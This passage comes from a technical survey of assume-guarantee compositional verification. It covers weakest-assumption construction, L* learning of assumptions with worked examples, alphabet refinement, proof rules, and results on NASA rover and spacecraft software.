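The problem is worse for components that communicate by sending messages into each other's queues, because an unrestricted environment can keep adding messages. In *Verification of Asynchronous Systems with an Unspecified Component*, Abbasi, Ghassemi and Khosravi (2017) warn that the direct construction may not finish within the available time and memory. They instead ask the engineer for a rough description of the missing part, listing the replies the known components expect to each message they send it. The tool builds a stand-in from this list,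 runs the known components with it, and stops exploring a path as soon as the property fails. In two case studies, this produced smaller assumptions in less time than the direct method. The result is somewhat less general, since it applies only to environments that keep to the listed replies.

### Results on NASA software

The first real application was to the K9 Mars Rover, an experimental vehicle at NASA's Ames Research Center. Its executive, the program that carries out plans, has several threads that coordinate through mutexes. Giannakopoulou and colleagues translated the developers' flowchart-like design documents into LTSs by hand, so their results apply to the design, not the code. The component consisted of ExecCondChecker, which monitors whether the conditions in a plan hold, and the mutexes it uses. The main coordinating thread, called the Executive, was part of the environment.

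They first looked for race conditions (unprotected simultaneous access) on a variable that ExecCondChecker shares with the Executive. The component and property together had 426 states. Minimisation reduced these to 18, and error propagation then reduced them to 10. The final assumption had 12 states, including the sink.

The researchers expected the assumption to require the environment to hold the mutex whenever it touched the variable, as in the writer example. The assumption was weaker than that, because nobody else can change the variable while the environment holds the mutex. If the environment writes a value and then reads back a different one while holding the mutex, which can never happen, the assumption moves to the sink state and permits anything. The algorithm had found the weakest assumption, as intended, but the extra permissions were of no practical use and made the mutex rule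 harder to recognise.

The second property came from a developer who suspected a bug but could not produce a run that showed it. The property was that once the Executive has read a certain variable, ExecCondChecker must not read it until the Executive has cleared it. The model had 524 states, which fell to 9 after minimisation, 7 after error propagation and 6 after the subset construction. Adding the sink state brought the assumption to 7 states. The assumption required the environment to acquire a mutex before reading the variable and to keep it until the variable was clear. The Executive's design met this condition, so the design did not contain the suspected bug. The developers also found it useful to see which part of the requirement each module was responsible for.

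The 2005 paper adds a case in which the environment did not satisfy the assumption. Remote Agent was an AI system that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1, launched in 1998. It could run several tasks at once, and each task might need a sensor to keep a certain value. A lock table recorded the required values, with an "achieved" bit for each. A monitoring process called the Daemon compared the table with the actual values and was supposed to interrupt the affected tasks if the two differed.

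With the Daemon as the component, Giannakopoulou and colleagues obtained an 11-state assumption. It required the achieved bit to be set whenever a task relying on the value was running. The rest of the system violated this assumption. One task could set the sensor correctly, and a second task could read the right value and start work before the first had set the bit. If a fault then changed the sensor while the bit was still unset, the Daemon would not interrupt any task.

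Finding this counterexample took 2,142 states, compared with 6,240 for a similar one in the whole system. The saving was modest, but the researchers expected larger savings with larger components, since the Daemon was small compared with the rest of the system. Model checking had already found the bug before the flight, and the developers had fixed it.

### Supervisory control and submodule construction

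By 2002, engineers in other fields had worked on similar problems for about two decades. The two closest to assumption generation differ from it mainly in purpose.

| Problem | Given | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest assumption | a component and a safety property | a condition for judging any environment |
| Supervisory control | a machine or process, a requirement, and a list of the events that a controller can block | a controller to run alongside the machine |
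| Submodule construction | a specification of the whole system and a model of one part | the missing part |

Supervisory control began with work by Ramadge and Wonham in the 1980s. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, they survey the theory, which applies to systems that change through separate events, from operating systems to factory lines. The controlled system is the *plant*, and the controller is the *supervisor*. The supervisor can disable *controllable* events, such as starting a motor, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a sensor reading. The plant corresponds to the component and the supervisor to the environment.

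The calculation in Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* is also similar. It starts from a set of desired event sequences and repeatedly shrinks it to remove sequences after which an uncontrollable event could take the plant outside the set, much as backward propagation removes states from which a hidden step leads to π. The calculation stops when the set no longer changes. For finite-state systems, it always stops and yields the largest set that a supervisor can enforce.

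*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) describes the standard goal as a supervisor that is safe, respects uncontrollable events, restricts the plant as little as possible and is *nonblocking*, meaning that the plant can always complete its task. The basic 2002 algorithm has no equivalent of the nonblocking requirement.

Supervisory control theory also helps to explain why there is only one weakest assumption. Suppose a supervisor must prevent event b from ever following event a, and it can block a but cannot see it happen. It can block a every time, or it can allow a and block b every time. Neither policy is more permissive than the other, and no supervisor can combine them, because it would have to know whether a had occurred. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) states more generally that two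 sets of behaviour may each satisfy *observability*, the condition for control under limited observation, while their union does not.

The difficulty disappears if the supervisor can see every event that it can block. In that case, according to *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019), observability is equivalent to *normality*, a generally stricter condition that unions do preserve. All the acceptable policies can then be merged into a single most permissive policy. An environment in the 2002 setting always meets this condition, because it can block an action only by not taking part in it, and it sees every action it takes part in.

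Submodule construction is the problem of finding the remaining parts of a system when some are already given. Giannakopoulou and colleagues trace it to a 1983 paper by Merlin and Bochmann on communication protocols, which outlined a construction much like their own but left important steps to the reader. *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) defines the general problem as finding, for a part A and a goal B, the largest x such that A combined with x refines B, where "refines" means "is at least as specific as". If A is the component, B the safety property, and refinement means having no traces that the property forbids, then the largest x is the weakest assumption.

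Many versions of the problem require equality, so the finished system must be able to do everything in the specification and nothing outside it. A missing part that refuses every action would then usually fail, although it may satisfy a weakest assumption. And since the aim is to build something, a designer does not always want the most general solution.

*Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (2021) considers two machines in a chain, where the output of the first is the input of the second. If the second machine is missing, the general method again needs a subset construction that is exponential in the size of the first, because the second machine does not observe the first's inputs. If the first machine is missing, no subset construction is necessary and the problem takes polynomial time, because the missing machine produces all of the known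 machine's inputs and can therefore track its state.

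## Learning an assumption with the L* algorithm

The direct construction returns nothing until it has processed the whole component. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) proposed starting from small guesses instead. A learning algorithm generates an assumption, and a model checker tests it on the component and then on the actual environment. Each failed test leads to a better guess, and the process stops as soon as it determines whether this particular system is safe.

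The learning algorithm is L*, which Angluin published in 1987 and Rivest and Schapire later improved. Angluin did not design it for verification. L* identifies an unknown set of sequences, provided that some finite automaton recognises the set and that a *teacher* can answer two kinds of question:

- **Membership query:** does this sequence belong to the set?
- **Conjecture:** does this automaton recognise exactly the set? If not, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly.

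The unknown set here is the language of the weakest assumption, which consists of the harmless traces. The teacher is a program that has models of the component and its environment but not the weakest assumption, so it works out its answers by model checking.

L* produces *deterministic finite automata* (DFAs). A DFA resembles an LTS, but each state either accepts or rejects, and every state has exactly one transition for every action. Every extension of a harmful trace is also harmful, so the DFAs in this application have at most one rejecting state. Deleting this state gives an ordinary LTS.

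### Asking about a single trace

To answer a membership query for a trace t, the teacher checks the triple ⟨t⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩. The teacher turns t into an LTS whose states form a line, with one transition per action. This LTS has the whole interface alphabet, so the component cannot perform any interface action except the next one in t. The 2008 paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues proves that the triple holds exactly when t belongs to the weakest assumption.

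In the communication channel example, Input is the component, Output is the environment and Order is the property. The interface actions are *send*, *output* and *ack*, and *input* is hidden. The trace ⟨output⟩ is harmful because it can happen before any *input*. The trace ⟨send⟩ is harmless. So is ⟨ack⟩, because Input never takes part in an *ack* before it has sent something.

In practice, the tool of Cobleigh and colleagues simulates the trace on the component and the property. If the component is nondeterministic, the simulation has to track every state the component might be in, as the subset construction does, but only for the traces that L* queries.

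### The observation table

L* records the answers in an *observation table*. The table has a row for every prefix in a set S and every extension of such a prefix by one action, and a column for every suffix in a set E. The cell in row s and column e records whether s followed by e belongs to the unknown set.

If two prefixes lead to the same state of an automaton, every continuation has the same result after both. So if their rows differ in even one cell, the prefixes lead to different states. The prefixes in S represent the states found so far, and the suffixes in E distinguish those states.

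Both sets start with only the empty sequence, λ. For Input, the first queries give "true" for λ, *send* and *ack*, and "false" for *output*. A table is *closed* if the row of every extension also occurs as the row of some prefix in S. This one is not, because no prefix in S has the row "false". L* therefore adds *output* to S and fills in the rows for its extensions, which closes the table:

| Prefix | Role | λ |
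|---|---|---|
| λ | in S | true |
| output | in S | false |
| send | extension | true |
| ack | extension | true |
| output, then any action | extension | false |

L* can now build a candidate automaton from the table. Each prefix in S becomes a state, λ is the initial state, and a state accepts if its entry in column λ is "true". An action a leads from state s to the state whose row matches that of the extension sa. In this table, *send* and *ack* lead from λ back to λ, and *output* leads to the rejecting state. Deleting the rejecting state leaves a first conjecture with one state, which allows *send* and *ack* in any order and forbids *output*.

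### Testing the conjecture on the component

The teacher does not have the assumption that L* is trying to learn, so it tests a conjecture A by checking the premises of the two-premise rule in turn, starting with ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩. If this triple fails, A allows a trace on which M₁ violates P. The teacher takes the model checker's counterexample, deletes all actions outside the interface, and returns the rest to L*.

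The first conjecture, the crudest of the candidate assumptions discussed earlier, fails in this way. The model checker finds the run ⟨input, send, ack, input⟩, whose interface part is ⟨send, ack⟩.

L* now has to find out where the candidate went wrong. It takes longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample and replaces each with the prefix that labels the state the candidate has reached. Then it makes a membership query for the result:

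| Beginning replaced | Sequence queried | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | send, ack | false |
| "send", by λ | ack | true |
| "send, ack", by λ | λ | true |

The answer changes when λ replaces *send*. The candidate is in the same state after *send* as at the start, but *ack* is harmful after *send* and not at the start. L* therefore adds the suffix *ack* to E.

Such a change always exists. The first query is the counterexample itself, so its answer is the correct classification. The last query is the label of the state in which the candidate ends, so its answer is the candidate's classification. Because the candidate was wrong, these two answers differ, and the answer must change somewhere in between. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026) explain in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* how Rivest and Schapire's method finds this point by binary search. It queries the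 middle of the sequence and keeps the half whose two ends have different answers, so a counterexample of length m needs about log m queries. Angluin's original version added the counterexample and all its prefixes to S, which can make the table much larger.

With the new column, the row for *send* is "true, false". No prefix in S has that row, so *send* joins S. The next closed table is:

| Prefix | Role | λ | ack |
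|---|---|---|---|
| λ | in S | true | true |
| output | in S | false | false |
| send | in S | true | false |
| ack | extension | true | true |
| send, output | extension | true | true |
| send, send | extension | true | true |
| send, ack | extension | false | false |
| output, then any action | extension | false | false |

The second conjecture has two states. At the start, *ack* changes nothing and *send* leads to the other state. From there, *output* and *send* lead back to the start, and *ack* is forbidden. Input satisfies Order under this assumption, so the teacher checks the other premise and finds that Output satisfies the assumption, which proves the channel correct.

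The table contains 17 different sequences, but the teacher needs to simulate only ten. The other seven extend a sequence already known to be harmful, so the teacher can answer "false" without simulating them. Cobleigh and colleagues recommend this shortcut, which works for every safety property.

### When the environment breaks the assumption

If M₂ does not satisfy A, the model checker returns a trace of M₂ that A forbids. Either the system is unsafe or A is stronger than necessary. To determine which, the teacher restricts the trace to the interface actions and uses it as a membership query.

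Suppose the output component had a bug and acknowledged each item before outputting it. It would then have the trace ⟨send, ack⟩, which the second conjecture forbids. The query returns "false", together with the run ⟨input, send, ack, input⟩ of Input that violates Order. The environment's trace and the component's run agree on every interface action, so they combine into a run of the whole system. The teacher reports this run as a real violation, and learning stops. (The two might not fit together if the assumption used only some of the interface actions.)

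The variant Output′, which can accept several *send* actions in a row, violates the second conjecture on the trace ⟨send, send, output⟩. This time the query returns "true", which means the assumption was too strong, so L* receives the trace as a counterexample.

The candidate had returned to its initial state after ⟨send, send⟩, and *output* is harmful there. L* therefore adds the suffix *output*. With this column, the row for *ack* contains only "true" and matches no row in S, so *ack* becomes a new state. This state corresponds to the sink state θ of the direct construction.

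The third conjecture has three states and errs in the other direction, by allowing too much. The trace ⟨send, output⟩ still leads back to the start state, and *ack* now leads from there to the sink, so the environment may do anything after one ordinary exchange. For example, the conjecture allows ⟨send, output, ack, output⟩, in which the second output has no matching input.

The check on Input reveals the error. From this counterexample, L* obtains the suffix ⟨ack, output⟩, which is harmless at the start but harmful after ⟨send, output⟩. The fourth conjecture has four states and is the weakest assumption. Both Input and Output′ pass their checks, so this channel is correct too.

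### Correctness, termination and the number of queries

The final answer is always correct because the teacher calls the system safe only when both premises of the rule hold, and unsafe only when the system has a run that violates the property.

The process ends after at most n − 1 wrong conjectures, where n is the number of states in the smallest DFA for the weakest assumption, including the rejecting state. The prefixes in S always have different rows, so they lead to different states of that DFA, and S never contains more than n prefixes. Each wrong conjecture adds at least one prefix to S, because the suffix from the counterexample separates an extension from the only prefix in S that had the same row, and the table is no longer closed. S already contains at least one prefix at the first conjecture, so it can grow at most n − 1 times.

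If L* reaches the weakest assumption, the check on M₁ succeeds by definition. The check on M₂ then determines whether the whole system satisfies the property, because any trace of M₂ that the weakest assumption forbids causes a real violation.

The number of membership queries is also bounded, by O(kn² + n log m), where k is the number of interface actions and m is the length of the longest counterexample. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2017) derive this bound in *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems (Full Version)*. The table has at most n + kn rows and n columns, so filling it takes O(kn²) queries, and the binary searches take about n log m more.

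For the channel with Output′, k is 3 and n is 5. L* made three wrong conjectures, one fewer than the maximum, and its last table had 16 distinct rows and four columns. A single counterexample can add more than one state. When Cobleigh and colleagues tested the K9 rover's executive, they obtained conjectures with 1, 2, 3 and 5 states before the tool found a real violation.

Learning can still be impractical despite these bounds. They depend on the size of the weakest assumption, which can be exponential in the size of the component. They also count each query as one step, however long it takes to simulate the trace. Each conjecture requires at least one run of the model checker, which may run out of memory.

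### Stopping before the weakest assumption

The teacher's answers always refer to the weakest assumption, but the process often ends before L* finds it. With Output as the environment, learning stopped at the second conjecture, which is stronger than the weakest assumption and was enough to prove the channel correct.

In *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) implement Angluin's original version of L* in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and give machine-checked proofs of its main properties. If the teacher answers membership queries correctly and returns only genuine counterexamples, L* terminates with a DFA no larger than the smallest one for the unknown set. If the teacher also never accepts a wrong conjecture, L* finds that smallest DFA. Cobleigh and colleagues designed their teacher to meet the first condition but not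 the second, so that L* can stop early. The learned assumption therefore never has more states than the smallest DFA for the weakest assumption, though the two may not be equivalent.

An assumption that has passed the check on M₁ can be reused to check any environment with the same interface. Any such environment that satisfies the assumption is safe, but unless the assumption is the weakest, some safe environments may not satisfy it, just as Output′ does not satisfy the second conjecture.

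It is also easy to assume that L* moves steadily from strong assumptions to weaker ones. The conjectures do gain states each time, but Păsăreanu and colleagues point out in the 2008 paper that their languages need not grow. The channel shows this:

| Conjecture | States | A harmful trace it allows | A harmless trace it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | send, ack | send, output |
| 2 | 2 | none | send, send, output |
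| 3 | 3 | send, output, ack, output | send, output, send, ack |
| 4 | 4 | none | none |

The second conjecture adds ⟨send, output⟩ to the first and removes ⟨send, ack⟩, so neither assumption is weaker than the other. The third conjecture is weaker than the second but no longer safe. Cobleigh and colleagues suggest that intermediate assumptions can be useful if memory runs out, since they give some idea of what the component requires. But as in the table, the latest conjecture may allow harmful traces even if an earlier one did not, so it is better to keep the last one that passed the check on the component.

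Stopping early does not guarantee the smallest sufficient assumption either. The previous section described an artificial component that can fail if a *c* occurs exactly twenty actions after an *a*. Its weakest assumption has more than a million states, but a one-state assumption that forbids *c* is enough to prevent the failure. L* can never propose this smaller assumption, because the trace ⟨c⟩ is harmless on its own. The table therefore records it as "true", and every conjecture has to allow it.

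### Newer learning algorithms

Any algorithm that uses the same two kinds of question can replace L* without changes to the teacher. Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, a long-standing alternative, stores its tests in a tree instead of a table. Chen and colleagues, who used learning to prove safety for systems with any number of processes, found that it usually needed a few more conjectures than L* but far fewer membership queries. For learning assumptions, it could be faster or slower than L*, because a membership query only simulates one trace, while a conjecture requires a search through the component's states.

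A more recent algorithm, L#, keeps all the answers in a tree of observed sequences. It treats two points in the tree as different states once the same continuation has given different results from each. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) describes L# as state of the art and reports that it outperforms L*.

*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) adapts L# to systems in which every output after an error is also an error. The adapted algorithm stops a query at the first error and does not explore further. It can also use prior knowledge about which sequences avoid errors. The improvement ranged from about one order of magnitude with limited knowledge to several with strong knowledge.

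Harmful traces have the same structure, since no later action can repair a violation. An assumption generated for an earlier version of a component might also serve as prior knowledge. But Kruger and colleagues studied systems that a learner can only test from outside, such as network protocols, where most of the effort goes into testing conjectures. The savings would probably be smaller here, because a model checker replaces those tests and the 2003 method already skips extensions of harmful traces.

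Other recent work changes the answers the teacher can give. A sufficient assumption may allow or forbid a harmless trace that M₂ can never perform. L* cannot use this freedom because its teacher must answer "true" or "false". Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, let the teacher answer "don't care" and find the smallest automaton that fits the remaining answers. They name assumptions in compositional verification as one application, but their experiments use randomly generated and industrial benchmarks for other learning problems. The algorithm of Stan and colleagues also accepts "don't know" as an answer, but returns any valid automaton, which may not be the smallest.

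### Learning or calculating directly

Learning is better when the environment's model is available and the aim is to verify one particular system. The environment then determines how much detail the assumption needs, so a small assumption may be enough even if the weakest one is huge. Learning also gives partial results. The direct construction is better when the component's deterministic form fits in memory and the assumption has to serve many environments, because a single calculation covers them all.

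The choice is harder without a usable model of the environment. Păsăreanu and colleagues faced this problem in 2023 with the taxiing aircraft, whose environment included a camera and a neural network. They calculated the weakest assumption directly and used it to monitor the network's outputs while the system ran. A stronger assumption would have been less suitable because it could raise alarms about safe outputs.

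L* can learn the weakest assumption without M₂ if something else replaces the check on the environment. Cobleigh and colleagues suggest *conformance testing*, which generates sequences designed to expose any difference between the conjecture and the correct automaton. No finite set of tests can rule out every wrong automaton. Kruger and colleagues explain that such tests guarantee that the conjecture is correct only if the correct automaton is within some size limit, such as having at most a certain number of states more than the conjecture.

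*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) describes how to replace the tests with a search for a trace that the conjecture forbids but the component can complete without an error. Hidden actions cause false alarms in this search. In the channel, for example, an *output* at the start is safe if the hidden *input* has already happened. Such a run makes an assumption that forbids *output* at the start look too strong.

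A membership query can expose one such false alarm, but an exact check has to make the component deterministic by the subset construction, which is the step learning was meant to avoid. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu note that tools often rely on heuristics instead. If the component is already deterministic from the environment's point of view, the exact check is easy, but so is constructing the assumption directly.

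*Static Analysis Under Non-Deterministic Program Assumptions* (2026) removes the learning loop. Its method analyses each component once, tracking symbolically how the results depend on the assumptions. To prove a property of the whole system, it then checks whether the components' results are consistent. The method produces a family of sufficient conditions instead of a single weakest one. According to the paper, it faces a sharper trade-off between precision and scale than related methods that infer missing conditions logically.

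## Choosing the interface actions and dividing the system

Before an algorithm can generate an assumption, someone has to decide how to divide the system into a component and an environment, and which interface actions the assumption may include. Both decisions were already made in the earlier examples. These decisions can determine whether compositional checking takes less computation than checking the whole system.

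### How the alphabet affects the assumption

The assumptions so far used all the actions in the interface alphabet, but a tool can also use a subset of these actions. L* then queries fewer extensions of each prefix and often learns a smaller automaton.

The drawback is that the assumption no longer records when the omitted actions happen, so the component may perform them whenever it is ready. If a trace over the full alphabet leads the component to an error, deleting actions from the trace leaves the component fewer actions to synchronise on, and the same run to the error is still possible. Harmful traces therefore stay harmful when shortened, and harmless ones may become harmful. Păsăreanu and colleagues proved in 2008 that the weakest assumption over a smaller alphabet is stronger than the one over the full alphabet, or equal to it.

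The communication channel is an extreme case. Without *send*, the assumption for Input can include only *output* and *ack*. An *output* at the start is harmful, as before, and an *ack* at the start is now harmful too, because Input may already have sent an item that has not been output. The weakest assumption over these two actions forbids both from the start, so the real Output component violates it even though the channel is correct.

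A proof with a small alphabet is still valid, because the two-premise rule works for an assumption over any part of the interface. But a violation reported with a small alphabet may be a false alarm.

### A server with two clients

*Towards a Compositional SPIN* (Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, 2006) uses a small example in which two clients share a resource. A client sends a *request*, and the server answers with *grant* or *deny*. After a grant, the client uses the resource and then sends *cancel*. The property is mutual exclusion, which means that once one client receives a grant, the other must not receive one until the first has cancelled.

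Take the two clients as the component and the server as the environment. Each client has four interface actions, which makes eight in total. The result depends on how many of them the assumption may mention:

| Actions in the assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| all eight | proof, with an eight-state assumption |
| *grant* and *cancel* for both clients | proof, with a three-state assumption |
| the same four without client2.cancel | false alarm |

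The three states of the smaller assumption record whether the resource is free, held by client 1 or held by client 2. Requests and denials do not affect mutual exclusion, so an assumption that tracks them is needlessly large.

Client 2's cancellation does matter. The server can perform this harmless trace:

⟨client2.request, client2.grant, client2.cancel, client1.request, client1.grant⟩

Without client2.cancel in the alphabet, the trace shrinks to ⟨client2.grant, client1.grant⟩. The clients can perform these two actions with no cancellation in between, so the learner reports a violation of mutual exclusion. This is a false alarm because, in the server's full trace, client 2 cancels before client 1 receives its grant.

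### Refining the alphabet

Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou picked the smaller alphabet by hand. The 2008 paper automates the choice with a loop called *alphabet refinement*:

1. Start with the interface actions that occur in the property.
2. Learn an assumption over the current alphabet. If the proof succeeds, the system is safe.
3. If the learner reports a violation, take the environment's trace, restore all its interface actions, and run the component with it. If the component still reaches an error, the violation is real.
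4. Otherwise it is a false alarm. Add one or more interface actions and return to step 2.

To decide which actions to add, the tool compares the environment's trace with the component's run to the error. In the false alarm above, that run is ⟨client1.request, client2.request, client2.grant, client1.grant⟩. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried three rules:

- **AllDiff** adds every action that occurs in only one of the two sequences. Here that is client2.cancel, exactly the action that was missing.
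- **Forward** compares the sequences from the start and adds both actions at the first position where they differ. It adds the two *request* actions, which do not remove the false alarm.
- **Backward** does the same from the end. It adds client1.request, which doesn't help either.

If the server's trace stays the same, Forward and Backward both find client2.cancel in the next round. AllDiff is not always the better rule, though. It can add many useless actions at once, and it adds nothing if the two sequences contain the same actions in a different order. (In this example the loop would need no refinement, because client2.cancel occurs in the property and is in the alphabet from the start.)

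The loop must end as long as each round adds an action, because the interface is finite and every violation found with the full alphabet is real. But learning restarts from scratch in each round.

Chaki and Strichman independently published a similar method in 2007. Theirs starts with an empty alphabet and computes the smallest one that removes all the false alarms found so far. Finding the smallest alphabet is NP-hard, so the computation required can grow very quickly with the number of actions. The rules above require much less computation but may add more actions than necessary.

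### More than two components

The simplest way to handle several components is recursion. The tool takes M₁ as the component and everything else as its environment, and looks for an assumption A₁. It then treats A₁ as the property that the rest of the system must satisfy, takes M₂ as the next component, and so on. For three components, the proof consists of:

1. ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨A₁⟩
3. ⟨true⟩ M₃ ⟨A₂⟩

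Each assumption must be strong enough to protect one component and weak enough for the remaining components to satisfy together. The order of the components affects the size of the interfaces. For their experiments, Păsăreanu and colleagues generated every order and chose the one with the smallest total interface size, but ten components have over 3.6 million orders, so for some larger systems they reused the best order from a smaller version.

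In the recursive rule, the last component has to satisfy its assumption without help. A *circular rule* that goes back to Grumberg and Long in 1991 relaxes this by using M₁ again at the end. For two components, it requires:

1. ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨A₁⟩
3. ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A₂⟩

In the channel example, Output′ can accept several *send* actions in a row, so on its own it violates the two-state assumption that L* found for Input. With the circular rule, A₁ can be that assumption and A₂ can be the condition that *send* and *ack* alternate. Input satisfies A₂ on its own, and Output′ satisfies A₁ whenever A₂ holds. The proof succeeds with two assumptions of two states each, whereas the two-premise rule needed the four-state weakest assumption.

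The rule is sound because its circular reasoning starts from an unconditional premise, that M₁ satisfies A₂. It follows that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy A₁, and therefore P. Without such a premise, circular reasoning can fail. *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning* (Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) gives an example with two identical components. Each can begin with either action *a* or action *b*, and the property requires *a* to come first. If each component is checked under the assumption that its environment satisfies the property, both pass, because the assumption rules out runs that begin with *b*. Yet the two components together can begin with *b*, because each check assumes that the other component prevents this, and neither does.

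Barringer and colleagues repaired this with a *symmetric rule*, which gives each component its own assumption. The 2008 paper extends it to any number of components:

- Each component Mᵢ must satisfy P under its assumption Aᵢ.
- Any trace that all the assumptions forbid must satisfy P.

To see why this works, suppose the whole system could violate P. Every component would take part in the violating run, so every assumption would have to forbid the corresponding trace. The second condition rules out such a trace. In the example with *a* and *b*, starting with *b* violates P and both assumptions forbid it, so the proof correctly fails.

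The tool runs a separate copy of L* for each component. When the second condition fails, it replays the offending trace on every component. If every component can violate P on that trace, the violation is real. Otherwise, the tool weakens the assumption of each component that cannot violate P on it. Alphabet refinement also works with the symmetric and circular rules.

### Measurements from 2008

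Păsăreanu and colleagues tested these methods in the model checker LTSA on a PC with a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 processor and 1 GB of memory. They limited each run to 30 minutes. The models included a self-service gas station, a user interface called Chiron that notifies "artists" of events, and the resource arbiter from NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. The arbiter prevents conflicts between programs, called users, that need the same equipment. For the arbiter, the property was that the rover never drives and communicates at the same time. The real software has 11 users and 15 resources, but the 2008 models had two to six users.

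This table compares recursive learning with alphabet refinement to checking the whole system at once. Memory figures for learning cover only the model checker.

| System | States in largest assumption | Refined learning | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 3 customers | 25 | 13 s, 2.4 MB | 0.03 s, 1.4 MB |
| Gas station, 5 customers | 25 | 47 s, 5.3 MB | 0.78 s, 6.3 MB |
| Chiron, property 1, 5 artists | 4 | 6.6 s, 7.8 MB | 1.2 s, 13 MB |
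| Chiron, property 2, 5 artists | 76 | over 30 minutes | 1.5 s, 16 MB |
| Rover arbiter, 4 users | 10 | 14 s, 9.6 MB | 1.5 s, 14 MB |
| Rover arbiter, 5 users | 12 | 35 s, 19 MB | 28 s, 14 MB |
| Rover arbiter, 6 users | 14 | 92 s, 47 MB | out of memory after 600 s |

Learning did best on the rover arbiter with six users. Whole-system checking was faster in the other 15 cases the paper reports, often by a wide margin. Learning sometimes saved memory, which matters more when memory is the limit, but the savings were mostly small.

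Alphabet refinement made a large difference, as recursive learning without it finished only one of the 16 cases within the time limit. The rule for adding actions also affected learning time. For the gas station with three customers, split into two parts, learning took 2.7 seconds with Backward, 7.8 with AllDiff and 37 with Forward. But refinement could also slow the check down. For Chiron's first property with four artists, a two-part check took 28 seconds without refinement and 154 with Backward, and the largest assumption shrank only from 39 states to 38.

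The recursive rule worked best overall, but the symmetric rule solved some cases that the recursive rule could not. With refinement, the symmetric rule took 58 seconds for Chiron's second property with five artists and 48 seconds for the rover arbiter with six users, but it ran out of time on the gas station with four or five customers.

The time learning takes depends partly on how the tool is built. In their 2006 work, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou ran the model checker SPIN separately for every query, and compiling the model took 1.28 of the 1.34 seconds that each membership query required. Compiling the model only once cut the time to generate an assumption for one user of the rover arbiter from 818 seconds to 185.

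### The study of all two-way divisions

A poor result for compositional checking might only reflect a bad division of the system. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested this by dividing each of a set of systems into two parts in every possible way. A system with ten modules has 511 such divisions. The researchers used two verifiers, LTSA and FLAVERS, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated parts, such as customers.

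Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a larger system than whole-system checking could in only a few cases, and even then the system was only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke called the results "discouraging". The finding is especially damaging because they searched all the divisions, whereas an engineer would normally have to pick one in advance.

Păsăreanu and colleagues describe an earlier version of the study more favourably. It covered four properties of the gas station and nine of Chiron, and for most of them learning did better than whole-system checking and produced single-state assumptions. The two accounts are compatible, since a method can save work on a system of a given size without making it feasible to check much larger ones.

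The earlier version, which did not use alphabet refinement, had found that learning did badly on some properties. Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately chose some of these, so their tables probably understate how well refined learning does on typical properties. The tables are still consistent with the study's conclusion, because refined learning handled a larger system than whole-system checking on only one model, the rover arbiter, where it reached six users instead of five.

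### Dividing the system automatically

Trying every division is useful for research but takes far too much computation for routine use. In *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition* (2006), Nam and Alur instead let a program choose one. Their systems consist of true-or-false variables, and a division assigns each variable to one part. If a variable in one part affects a variable in another, the parts must communicate about it. Each such variable can double the size of the alphabet, so 20 of them can produce over a million letters.

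The program represents the system as a *hypergraph*, a network in which one edge can join any number of points. Each variable is a point, and each edge joins a variable to all the variables that depend on it. A standard partitioning tool then divides the points into parts of roughly equal size and tries to cut as few edges as possible. The program repeats this with six tolerances for unequal parts and keeps the division whose largest part, including its communication variables, is smallest. On 14 examples that the researchers had divided by hand, the automatic division was at least as good as the manual one by this measure.

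They compared the complete method with the model checker NuSMV on 14 models, with a limit of two hours. Their tool was clearly better on ten. It checked one model in 0.3 seconds, compared with 157 for NuSMV, and another in 6.6 seconds, where NuSMV did not finish. NuSMV was far better on the other four. It checked one of them in 0.1 seconds, while their tool took 332 seconds because the learned assumptions had 131 states each. The comparison probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Four of the ten successes were variants of an artificial model built to have small assumptions, and the comparison omits two models that the tool had failed to finish in another test.

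The right number of parts was also hard to predict. Using four parts instead of two cut the time for one model from 1,526 seconds to 0.7. Another model took 283 seconds with two parts, but with three or four the assumptions were too large for the run to finish. Nam and Alur concluded that users have to experiment. A balanced division with few connections is easy to compute, but it does not guarantee a small assumption.

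### Dividing finely and regrouping

In 2024, Dardik and colleagues took a different approach, *recomposition*, which produced the two-phase commit result described earlier. Their tool splits a system into the smallest pieces it can, ideally one for each variable, then regroups them into larger components. Regrouping the four pieces of two-phase commit into three components cut verification time with ten resource managers from 92 seconds to 51.

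Without learning assumptions, Recomposition starts with the component that contains the property's variables and adds the others one at a time, minimising each before adding it. It stops as soon as the error state becomes unreachable, because adding more components can only restrict the behaviour further. The order therefore matters, so the tool first adds the components that most directly affect the property's variables.

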